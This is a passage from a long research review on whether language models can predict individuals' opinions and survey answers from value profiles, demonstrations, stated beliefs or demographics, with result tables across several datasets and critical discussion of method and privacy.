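| Value profile | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The profile keeps 75% (0.12/0.16) of the information in the demonstrations. It lowers the decoder's loss from 1.00 to 0.88, which only raises the probability the decoder gives to the person's actual answer from about 37% to about 41% (geometric means).

The information is called "usable" because the result depends on the decoder. A postal code might predict political opinions well, but a decoder with no information about the neighborhood cannot use it. The same kinds of information might therefore rank differently with a different decoder. The figure can also be negative if the decoder learns a pattern from the training raters that does not hold for the test raters.

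### Results on six datasets

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | What the raters did | Items | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Answered an American opinion survey | 77 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Judged whether online comments were toxic | 19,000 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic | 990 | 160 | 65,000 |
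| ValuePrism | Judged actions morally | 31,000 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Gave opinions on British political questions | 1,100 | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Chose between two chatbot replies | 8,000 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

The next table gives the usable information, with profiles by Gemini and the largest number of demonstrations tested:

| Dataset | Demographics | Profile | Profile and demographics | Demonstrations |
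|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.105 |
| ValuePrism | none available | 0.286 | not tested | 0.305 |
| Habermas-Likert | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| PRISM | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

Overall, demonstrations were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics. Sorensen and colleagues base their conclusions on the first four datasets because the last two are small and their results noisy. On those four, profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the information in the demonstrations.

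Demographics barely improved accuracy on toxicity. For Hatespeech-Kumar, the decoder received 18 attributes, including political affiliation and whether the person had been a target of toxic comments, but accuracy rose only from 70.5% to 70.7%. A profile raised it to 74.8% and demonstrations to 76.3%. On DICES, accuracy with demographics was 72%, about the same as without them, while profiles raised it to 76% and demonstrations to 77%.

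Most of the uncertainty remains with all of these methods. On the three large datasets with human raters, a profile reduced the loss by only 10% to 12%. Better profiles could reduce it further, but some loss would remain even with a perfect description of a person's values, because people sometimes answer the same question differently.

The claim that profiles keep over 70% of the information also needs qualifying, because the encoder read every rating in the first part of a person's record, while the decoder saw only a limited number of demonstrations. DICES raters had about 400 ratings each, so a typical profile summarized around 200, whereas the decoder saw at most 16. The 71% figure for DICES therefore compares a summary of 200 ratings with 16 raw ones, and the profile must have lost more than 29% of what the full record contained. It was about as informative as four to eight demonstrations.

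The choice of encoder, the model that writes the profiles, mattered a lot. On Hatespeech-Kumar, Gemini 1.5 Pro's profiles kept 76% of the information, while those by the smaller and larger Gemma models kept 18% and 33%. On DICES, predictions were worse with the Gemma profiles than with no information. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so current models might write more useful profiles.

Sorensen and colleagues report that profiles and demographics together generally did best. Adding demographics to a profile clearly improved results on the two opinion surveys, OpinionQA and Habermas-Likert, but made no measurable difference on the other datasets. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates survey respondents from written descriptions of their values, similarly found that demographics added little when the description already contained the relevant values. Demographics seem to help mainly by filling gaps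 in the profile.

### Why demographics did well on OpinionQA

OpinionQA is the only dataset where demographics carried more information than profiles (0.128 against 0.117). Most of the demographic information came from politics. When Sorensen and colleagues gave the decoder one attribute at a time, political ideology carried 0.091, party 0.069, religion 0.022 and attendance at religious services 0.016. No other attribute, including race, sex, education and income, carried more than 0.004.

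Ideology here means a person's own answer to whether their views are conservative, moderate or liberal. Survey researchers conventionally treat this as a demographic attribute, but it is also a one-word summary of someone's political values. Sorensen and colleagues also report results for two groups of attributes. The group they label "identity" was worth 0.015, and the group they label "value" was worth 0.106. The exception therefore gives little support for using labels such as age and race.

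The choice of survey also strongly favored ideology. The data appear to come from Wave 92 of a long-running American panel survey, although Sorensen and colleagues call it Wave 27. According to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced OpinionQA, Wave 92 asked 10,221 people 77 questions about political views, while Wave 27 asked 4,135 people 96 questions about automation and driverless vehicles. Wave 92 matches the data in the profile study, and it fits the profiles' references to same-sex marriage and military strength. Pew Research Center's *The Political Typology* (2021) used Wave 92 to sort Americans into nine groups by their political values.

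### Grouping raters by profile

Individual profiles raise privacy concerns and may describe quirks that don't help prediction. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tested whether a few shared profiles could replace them. They randomly chose 100 of the encoder's profiles and had the decoder predict the ratings under each one. They then searched for the sets of two, four and eight profiles that predicted best when each rater was assigned the one that best fit their ratings.

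Suppose there are three raters and three candidate profiles, with these invented losses:

| Profile | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates insults | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Is sensitive to harm | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Judges by context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If everyone had to share one profile, "judges by context" would be best, with a total loss of 1.6. With two profiles, it is best to assign Ana and Ben to "tolerates insults" and Chloe to "is sensitive to harm", for a total loss of 1.0. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100, so the algorithm replaces one profile at a time with the best alternative until no replacement lowers the total loss, rather than trying every combination.

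A new rater joins the cluster whose profile best predicts their existing ratings. Many clustering methods require raters to have judged the same items, but this one does not, because the decoder can predict a rating for any item under any profile.

Two clusters kept 60% of the information in the demonstrations on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA (56% in the detailed results). Eight clusters kept 93% and 77%, more than individual profiles did. Shared profiles can do better because the algorithm assigns them based on how well they predict the person's ratings, whereas an individual profile is the encoder's guess and is not checked against the ratings. Clustering worked less well on the other two large datasets. On Hatespeech-Kumar, two clusters did slightly worse than no information and eight kept 46%. On ValuePrism, eight kept only 23%.

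Clusters also predicted better than the most informative single demographic attribute. Four clusters gave 0.109 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.091 for ideology, and two gave 0.064 on DICES, compared with 0.002 for country. But assigning someone to a cluster requires a sample of their past ratings, which is more information than one answer about ideology.

One OpinionQA cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had no information about anyone's ideology. On DICES, the clusters did not correspond to any demographic group. Their profiles mostly describe how readily a person calls something toxic, ranging from "high tolerance for offensive language and behavior" to sensitivity to unintended harm.

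Some entries in the DICES profiles describe rating habits more than values, such as applying standards inconsistently or focusing on the last message in a conversation. If raters differ mainly in how readily they call something toxic, it makes sense that two clusters capture so much of the variation between them. Such a profile would help predict a person's further toxicity ratings, but probably not their opinion on care homes.

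### Intelligibility, calibration and disagreement

A profile could predict well for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for example if the decoder had learned to associate a certain phrase with a certain answer. To check, Sorensen and colleagues ran the decoder on each item with 100 profiles and picked the two whose predictions differed most. They then asked a Gemini model to match each profile with its predictions.

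When asked about choosing not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "immoral" a probability of 94% with a profile that puts the collective good ahead of individual needs, and "moral" 92% with one that stresses individual liberty. Gemini matched such pairs correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% on the other datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

The decoder therefore responds sensibly to profiles. The test was fairly easy, though, because it used only the most divergent pairs, and the judge came from the same family of models as the encoder. The test also doesn't show that a profile describes the person accurately, since a model can draw sensible conclusions from a false description.

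The trained decoders were also well calibrated. When they gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. Calibration matters here because people who share values, like people who share a label, still disagree.

With calibrated probabilities, one can simulate a group of raters and predict which items they will disagree on. If one profile gives "toxic" a probability of 80% and another gives it 30%, raters with these profiles would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. Sorensen and colleagues averaged this agreement probability over 100 profiles for each item and compared the result with how often real pairs of raters had agreed. They could do this for the Hatespeech-Kumar, ValuePrism and Habermas-Likert datasets.

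The predictions were better than chance on the first two datasets, but they explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement (an R-squared below 0.2). This is partly because the real agreement rates are very coarse. When five people choose between two options, the share of pairs that agree can only be 100%, 60% or 40%. Simulated crowds may therefore predict agreement somewhat better than the R-squared suggests, but so far they are only a weak guide to which questions will be controversial.

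### Which test questions were new

Sorensen and colleagues tested the decoder on new raters, but with the same questions and conversations as in training. Training used about half of the raters and, on average, half of each one's ratings as targets, so the decoder learned from roughly a quarter of all ratings. By this estimate, it had seen about 2,400 answers to each of OpinionQA's 77 questions and 16 ratings of each DICES conversation. It could have learned, for instance, how people who favor limited government answer a particular question about taxes. Zhu and colleagues found that training on demographic personas carried over well to new groups but hardly at all to new questions. The results for OpinionQA and DICES do not rule out the same limitation for profiles.

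Hatespeech-Kumar is better evidence. Its comments averaged about two ratings each, so the decoder trained on roughly one rating for every two comments, and at least half of the comments did not appear in training. Profiles still carried about 20 times as much information as demographics. In PRISM, almost every test item was new, and profiles did better than demographics or demonstrations, but the differences are within the noise. In both datasets, the new items were of the same kind as the training items, so these results do not cover unfamiliar kinds of situation.

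In another experiment, Sorensen and colleagues took each of the six datasets in turn, averaged the parameters of the decoders trained on the other five, and tested the resulting decoder on it. The averaged decoder's loss was the same as the untrained model's or lower on every dataset, so some of what it had learned about using profiles carried over to a new task. Training on the dataset itself still gave the best predictions and calibration. All the decoders used profiles, so the experiment does not show whether profiles would work better than demographics on a new task.

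Other researchers have since tested profiles on new items without training a decoder. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 wrote a profile of each person from 100 of their ratings and used it to predict the other 50. The average error was 26.3 points without any information about the person and 23.3 with the profile. Showing GPT-4.1 the 100 ratings instead reduced the error to 19.6, so the profile gave a little under half the improvement that the ratings did.

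A profile based on everyone's average ratings gave an error of 26.0, hardly better than using no profile, which suggests that the improvement came from what was particular to each person. Li and colleagues conclude that current profiles miss some of what drives people's judgments. Their result shows that profiles help with new items, but they did not test whether profiles help more than demographic labels.

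*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won a competition on predicting how individual raters label irony, sarcasm and other features of text. Sorensen also led the profile study, but this system, which was judged only on accuracy, used raw ratings as demonstrations instead of profiles. Cutting the demonstrations to one per rater raised the error rate on irony from 28.9% to 30.5%, while removing demographics raised it to 29.5%. Removing demographics made no significant difference on the other three datasets.

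Profiles also failed to help predict people's reasons in the only test of this. Participants in the Habermas study had written a few sentences to justify each opinion, and Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to predict these texts. Demonstrations improved its predictions, but neither profiles nor demographics helped significantly. The demonstrations may have helped by revealing a person's writing style, and the dataset is the smallest of the six, so a larger study could find otherwise. So far, there is no evidence that a profile that predicts someone's verdict also helps predict how they would justify it.

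### The artificial raters in ValuePrism

Profiles did best on ValuePrism, which has no human raters. Sorensen and colleagues instead treat each of its values, rights and duties as a rater, and GPT-4's valence labels as the ratings. For example, the rater "honesty" might have a positive label for returning a lost wallet and a negative one for lying to a friend. The encoder must infer from such labels that the rater is honesty.

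Describing a ValuePrism rater is much easier than describing a person, because a single value lies behind all of the rater's answers and GPT-4 was given that value when it chose the labels. A person weighs many values against one another and may rank them differently from one topic to the next. ValuePrism also has no demographics to compare with, so the result is not evidence about human groups. Without ValuePrism, profiles kept 71% to 76% of the information on the large datasets, instead of 71% to 94%.

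The dataset does allow one comparison that the others do not, because the true value is known. Giving the decoder the name of the value, right or duty was worth 0.358, compared with 0.305 for 32 demonstrations and 0.286 for the encoder's profile. An accurate statement of values can therefore give a model more information than a long list of examples. Nobody knows a real person's true profile, but asking them directly may get closer to it than inferring it from their ratings.

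### Choosing and editing a profile

Sorensen and colleagues also make an ethical case for profiles, suggesting that it may be fairer to represent someone by values they endorse than by a group they never chose to join. People do not choose the country they were born in or the opportunities they grew up with. Circumstances shape values too, but people can reflect on their values and change them. The argument draws on luck egalitarianism, a family of views in political philosophy which hold that it is unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck. Sorensen and colleagues would still collect demographics to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

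A profile is also written in ordinary language, so the person it describes could read and correct it. Most systems that model their users, such as video recommenders, store what they learn in a form few people could interpret. Sorensen and colleagues compare correcting a profile to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit together. The intelligibility test suggests that an edit would usually change the predictions in the expected direction.

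Editing a profile can, however, make it less accurate at predicting the person's judgments. Someone who votes against every tax increase might replace "distrusts government" with "cares about the poor" because that is how they would like to be. The new profile may represent them more fairly in their own view but predict their next vote less well. Which matters more depends on whether the profile is used to forecast the person's judgments or to act on their behalf.

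The main risk is that a profile is a guess about matters people may want to keep private. Someone who rates a few dozen comments for toxicity has not agreed to an analysis of their politics. Leaving out demographics does not make a profile anonymous. In *ExpertIVS*, a model given descriptions of people's values correctly inferred between 39.5% and 59.2% of their demographic attributes, depending on the country, and it identified the country of every German respondent. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles, for instance through an interview, so that they can decide what to reveal.

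The inferred profile may also be wrong, because several sets of values can explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily, and their instructions increase this risk by inviting speculation. One of the shared DICES profiles describes its raters as lacking awareness of subtle toxicity and possibly biased toward certain demographics, which is a serious claim to record about people who merely clicked "not toxic" more often than others.

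An encoder could be more cautious. In *Value Faces* (2026), a language model scores how strongly a person's conversations express each of Schwartz's ten values, and it can answer "no data" when a conversation contains no evidence about a value. In pilot tests without this option, the model gave low scores to values that had not come up. The model also rates its confidence in each score, which determines the score's weight in the final profile.

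Letting people check their profiles will catch some errors but not all. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes participants' reactions to values a model inferred from their chats. The model confused private feelings of shame with concern for one's public image, and curiosity with a desire for control. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which appears to discuss the same study, reports that five of the 20 participants preferred the model's chart of their values to the one from their own questionnaire answers. One of them thought the model might have picked up what they really believed rather than what they wanted to believe. That participant may be right, but the preference also raises the concern that a model could persuade people to accept values they do not hold, and those people would see nothing in their profiles to correct.

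## Predicting new opinions from a person's stated beliefs

A language model given some of a person's opinions can predict others better than one given only their demographics, but most of the benefit comes from opinions on closely related subjects. Two studies from 2024 tested how far this benefit extends, one by giving models up to 200 of a person's survey answers and the other by giving them a single belief. The decoders in the value-profile study were trained on other people's answers to many of the test questions, but most of the models in this section had no such training. They had to rely on the person's known opinions and on what they had already learned about which opinions go together.

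### World Values Survey answers as statements

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into first-person statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers 253 questions, and the average person answered 242 of them. Another 31 questions provide demographic statements, for example that the person is an immigrant.

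Each question has a coarse and a fine-grained set of statements. For example, the survey measures life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The coarse version reduces this to "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", while the fine-grained version also distinguishes "very" from "somewhat".

The researchers set aside 800 people for testing. A model saw between 50 and 200 of a person's statements and had to predict which statement that person would choose on 39 other questions, three from each of 13 topics such as migration, corruption and religion. They repeated this with three sets of test questions and averaged the results.

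The test questions were new to the model, but it had been given the person's views on the same topics. Holding out 39 of the 253 questions leaves 214, so 200 statements cover nearly all of them. A model predicting one of a person's 12 answers about religion would typically have been given eight or nine of the others.

The table shows the share of correct predictions. The last three rows are methods that use other people's answers to the test questions:

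| Method | Coarse statements | Fine-grained statements |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% | not reported |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer overall | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on survey answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

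On the coarse statements, GPT-4o was about as accurate with 50 opinions as with a full set of demographics, and about three points more accurate with 200. Adding demographics to the opinions made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, but it improved the predictions of the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the ten untrained models, at 64.7%.

Three points is a small advantage given how much results can vary with the prompt. With 200 statements each time, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.2% in one of the researchers' comparisons and 54.3% in another, apparently because the task format differed.

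On the fine-grained statements, GPT-4o did worse with 200 opinions than with demographics alone. The opinions were informative, since the similar-respondents method reached 59.5% with them. GPT-4o may have identified which side a person was on but not how strongly they felt. A model that picked the right side 63.5% of the time and then guessed between "very" and "somewhat" would score about 32%, close to GPT-4o's 35.6%. Perhaps demographics helped because people in some countries choose the strongest option more readily than people in others.

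### What a lookup of similar people knows

The similar-respondents method predicts a person's answer from the answers of similar people, without using a language model. Suppose we want to predict whether a woman in Aldmoor condemns the move to a care home, and we know 200 of her other answers. The method finds the 24 people in the survey who share the most answers with her. If 17 of them condemn the move, it predicts that she does too. Jiang and colleagues chose 24 because it gave the best test results, but any number from 15 to 35 would have been nearly as accurate.

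This lookup beat GPT-4o by 10 points on the coarse statements and 24 on the fine-grained ones, but it used tens of thousands of other people's answers to the same question, which GPT-4o did not have. Unlike GPT-4o, it cannot make a prediction about a question nobody has answered.

Its success shows that a person's answers contain much more information about their remaining answers than GPT-4o extracted. GPT-4o also seems to have estimated poorly how common each opinion is. Always choosing the most common answer, with no information about the person, gave better predictions than GPT-4o did when given 200 statements of the person's beliefs. So anyone who has survey answers to the question of interest should use them before asking a model to guess.

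Newer models have the same weakness. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave demographics to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models and asked them to predict World Values Survey answers. The models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than a lookup of how people with the same demographics usually answer.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict answers, and they call the resulting models IndieValueReasoners. The training covered all 253 questions, so the models were tested on new people but not on new questions. The best model used only 1,600 training examples per question and slightly outperformed the full lookup. When the researchers limited the lookup to 1,600 people, its accuracy fell to 70.4% on the coarse statements and 54.4% on the fine-grained ones. But they drew the model's training examples separately for each question, so it probably learned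 from many more than 1,600 people in total.

The trained model can also learn which answers matter for which question. The lookup counts every shared answer equally, so for a question about God, it gives a person's confidence in banks as much weight as their belief in hell.

The best evidence on whether opinions are more informative than demographics comes from two other versions of the trained model. Jiang and colleagues trained one on demographic statements and the other on people's opinions, each with 800 examples per question. Tested with the kind of information it was trained on, the demographic version predicted 67.4% of the coarse answers correctly and the opinion version 73.5%. Always choosing the most common answer gets 65.0%, so demographics added about two points and opinions more than eight. The comparison is not quite even, because the model saw 200 opinions but at most 31 demographic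 facts.

The model trained on opinions scored 62.8% when given demographics, and the one trained on demographics scored 63.8% when given opinions. Both scores were below the score from always choosing the most common answer. A model trained on a mixture of opinions and demographics did well with either.

### The inequity index

Average accuracy can hide differences between groups, so Jiang and colleagues introduced a value inequity index, which is lower when a model's accuracy is more even across groups. For each attribute, such as sex or income, they take the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups, then average over the attributes. If a model were 60% accurate for men and 66% accurate for women, the standard deviation for sex would be 3 percentage points.

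Llama-3.1-70B and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o were both 63.7% accurate, but Llama-3.1-70B had an index of 1.94 and GPT-4o had an index of 2.87. Training lowered the index of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.97 to 2.22, partly because accuracy rose by 18 points for South Americans, whom the untrained model had predicted worst.

A group whose members agree with one another is easier to predict, so a high index doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands some groups less well. For example, all the respondents from Oceania were from New Zealand, and their answers were less varied than those from other continents. Most models predicted these answers well, including several trained only on people from elsewhere. Comparing a model's accuracy on each group with the accuracy of always choosing that group's most common answer would help to separate the two explanations.

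### One belief at a time

IndieValueCatalog does not show which of the 200 opinions helped. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by giving models one belief at a time, taken from a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The statements concern matters of fact, including ghosts, vaccines, gun deaths and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, so they are closer to Brackwater's belief about understaffed care homes than to Aldmoor's sense of duty.

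Beliefs on different topics tend to occur together, and researchers call the pattern of these connections a belief network. Chuang and colleagues took theirs from an earlier analysis of the same survey, which had estimated it as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between people's ratings for every pair of topics.
2. Use principal component analysis to summarize these correlations with a few underlying factors. Nine factors captured 72% of the variance, and further ones added little.
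3. Rotate the factors so that each topic is, as far as possible, strongly connected to one factor and weakly to the others.
4. Assign each topic to the factor with which it has the strongest connection.

The strength of the connection between a topic and a factor is called a loading. If λ(j, f) is the loading of topic j on factor f, the correlation between topics j and k is approximately

r(j, k) ≈ Σ λ(j, f) · λ(k, f), with the sum running over all factors f.

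Suppose talking to the dead has a loading of 0.8 on the ghost factor, leaving one's body has a loading of 0.7, and neither is connected to any other factor. Their correlation is about 0.56, so views on one would explain about 31% of the variation in views on the other. If gun control has a loading of only 0.05 on the ghost factor, its correlation with talking to the dead is 0.04, too low to be of much help in prediction. These loadings are invented, but they show why a single belief should help predict other beliefs in its own cluster but not those outside it.

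The clusters reflect which beliefs people hold together, whether or not those beliefs are logically connected. The cluster named after psychics includes mind reading and palm reading, but also the moon landing and whether food dropped on the floor for a few seconds can become contaminated.

For each cluster, Chuang and colleagues picked the topic with the highest loading and told the model the respondent's view on it. The model then played the respondent and rated the remaining 55 topics. The researchers coded ratings from −3 to 3 with no zero, and measured the average distance between the model's rating and the person's:

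| Information in the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Demographics and a belief from another cluster | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and a belief from the same cluster | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

A related belief reduced the error for every model. An unrelated one made almost no difference to three of them and increased the error for Llama.

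Chuang and colleagues conclude that demographics alone do not align a model with the person it plays. This holds for ChatGPT and Mistral, but demographics helped GPT-4o mini and Llama a little. GPT-4o mini had an error of 1.19 when given a related belief and no demographics, and 1.33 when given demographics including age, sex, race, education, income, location and political leaning.

The benefit varied a lot between clusters. With a related belief, ChatGPT's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on ghosts and other supernatural topics, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan ones such as gun control and global warming. This is probably because the demographic prompt already included political leaning, which is a weak guide to a person's views on ghosts. Political ideology was also the most informative attribute in the OpinionQA results.

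A model could have lowered its error by copying the rating in the prompt, since people tend to give similar ratings within a cluster. To test for copying, the researchers also stated each belief in reverse, so that the prompt contained both "certainly true" and "certainly false". ChatGPT's error rose from 1.34 to 1.41, still well below the 1.70 with demographics alone, so copying explains little of the improvement.

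However, the design favored the related beliefs. The network came from the same 564 people whose answers the models had to predict, and each belief in the prompt was the one most strongly connected to its cluster, so it was bound to be informative. The experiment does show that the models could use this information without seeing the network, presumably because they had learned from text that people who believe in one supernatural phenomenon often believe in others. A forecaster with an unfamiliar question would still have to work out which known beliefs are related to it.

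### Newer models with longer records

Both studies used models that are now old, but recent models show much the same limits on similar tasks. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a long-running panel of Dutch households. They gave models panel members' answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 and had the models predict the same people's answers to regular surveys in 2023, on subjects such as health, politics, religion and work.

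They compared several ways of describing a person. The background information covered 34 attributes, and the profile added a summary of past answers written by GPT-5.4. In the fullest version, the prompt also included the past answers closest in meaning to the questions being asked. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with 500 respondents:

| Information in the prompt | Exact matches | Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers |
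|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Background, profile and related past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Past answers improved predictions for individuals by only about two points over background information, but they helped more in predicting the distribution of answers across the sample. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, with up to 53.6% exact matches, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse. Jia and colleagues found the largest errors in distributions on questions about social integration, leisure and personality. They suggest these answers are hard to predict unless the person has already answered a directly related question.

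Scoring by exact matches gives a model credit for predicting what most people say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) removes this credit by subtracting the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. If the average is 60 out of 100 and a person answers 80, the model has to predict that this person's answer is above average. The score is the squared correlation between the two sets of differences, so a model that predicts only the average answer to each question gets zero.

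They applied this to predictions that other researchers had published, including GPT-4.1's predictions for 1,728 people on 133 questions from later studies. GPT-4.1 explained little of the variation between people: 0.1% with no information about them, 2.2% with their demographics and 4.4% with all their answers to an earlier survey. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models did no better, at 2.2% to 3.4%.

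People's inconsistency explains little of this failure. In a related dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between them was stable. A language model explained 5.3% of the variation in that dataset, and a standard regression using the same records explained 15.4%. Like Jiang and colleagues' lookup, the regression had access to other people's answers to the question. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

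A model can get better at telling people apart without becoming much more accurate. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), full survey records made models only slightly more accurate than demographics did, but clearly improved the correlation between predictions and people's answers. For example, suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. Predicting 3 for both gives an average error of one point, and so does predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order.

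Interviews may reveal more than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an accuracy of 0.83 on an American social survey for models given interviews with the people they represent, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographics. A score of 1 means that a model matches people's answers as well as they match their own earlier answers. Both scores include credit for common answers, but the difference between them should mostly reflect what the interviews revealed about each person.

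### Questions on a new topic

Ahn and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the topic. Leaving aside people's general tendency to give high or low answers, the model explained 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about which policies participants supported, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. People's answers were about equally stable in both sets. The results do not show whether the earlier survey contained little that was relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use what was there.

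*ExpertIVS* provides a more direct test because it withholds all of a person's answers on one topic, such as religion. It covers 480 World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and the same 13 topics as IndieValueCatalog. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict the withheld answers from the person's demographics and their answers on the other 12 topics. A prediction counted as correct if it fell in the same range as the true answer.

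The model's accuracy was 52.1% when it received statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog, and 57.4% when it instead received written summaries of the person's values on other topics. Accuracy was 90.8% when the summaries also covered the topic being tested, but the model could then read the answers instead of predicting them. Without demographic labels, accuracy on topics missing from the summaries fell from 57.4% to 54.8%, so the labels helped a little.

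Even with the summaries, accuracy on a hidden topic ranged from 42.2% for questions about national priorities to 71.2% for security. The advantage of summaries over statements varied by country, from 13.7 points in Britain to 0.1 in Egypt. The published comparison doesn't include always guessing the most common answer, which beat GPT-4o in Jiang and colleagues' study, so it is hard to tell how much of the 57.4% accuracy reflects knowledge of the individual.

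The summaries may have helped by putting the answers in a form the model could use better. Summaries have done worse in other comparisons, such as the value-profile study, where raw ratings usually predicted better than profiles. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) also describes mixed evidence. Summarizing interviews barely reduced accuracy, but a summary of 500 survey answers predicted less well than the full record. The paper suggests that how the information is organized matters as well as the amount.

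Training on more people's answers does not solve the problem of predicting answers on new topics either. Ahn and colleagues examined a 14-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 new ones, less than the 1.8% that GPT-4o-mini explained without that training.

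## Simulating national populations with value descriptions

A model that predicts individuals poorly may still predict a population well. Abels and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether value descriptions help with this. They built personas that each described the values of one real respondent to the World Values Survey, then averaged a model's answers over many personas from the same country. The results were closer to the country's real averages than those from country labels or demographic personas, especially for countries that models otherwise predict badly.

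### Ten answers turned into sentences

The personas use people's answers to the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. To simulate Moldova, for example, the method goes through these steps:

1. Draw respondents at random from the survey's Moldovan sample.
2. Replace each respondent's ten answers with ten sentences that start with "You". A language model has written one sentence for every possible answer, so people who gave the same answer get the same sentence.
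3. Put the sentences in a prompt that tells the model to answer as someone living in Moldova and to adopt this persona's values.
4. Ask a survey question that is not among the ten, and record the probability the model gives to each option.
5. Average these probabilities over all the personas.

With N personas π₁ to π_N, the forecast for an answer r to a question q is

P(r | q, country) = (1/N) · Σ P(r | q, πₙ), with the sum running over all personas.

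The best instructions were to write sentences that point to the right answer without suggesting much else about the person. For instance, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not make the model assume that the person is conservative in general. Sentences written without this caution gave significantly worse predictions. A value can only help with a new question if the model infers something from it, but models seem to infer too much, so a single opinion can evoke a stereotype much as a demographic label can.

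Other choices mattered less. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote equally useful sentences. Rewording the role-play instruction made only a modest difference, which the researchers measured on the ten map items rather than on the test questions.

### Results in ten countries

Abels and colleagues chose nine countries and territories from the outer edge of the map to span the full range of values, and added the United Kingdom as a typical Western country. They tested twelve models, from GPT-5.4 down to small open models, on 35 questions about family, work, religion, trust in institutions, politics and ethics.

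They compared value personas with three other prompts. The generic prompt told the model to answer as a typical human, the country prompt added the country's name, and the demographic personas described real people by attributes such as age, sex, education and nationality. The table shows the mean absolute error, as a share of the length of the answer scale, averaged over the twelve models:

| Country | Generic prompt | Country prompt | Demographic personas | Value personas |
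|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Sweden | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Japan | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Taiwan | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Colombia | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.117 |
| Moldova | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
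| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| All ten | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

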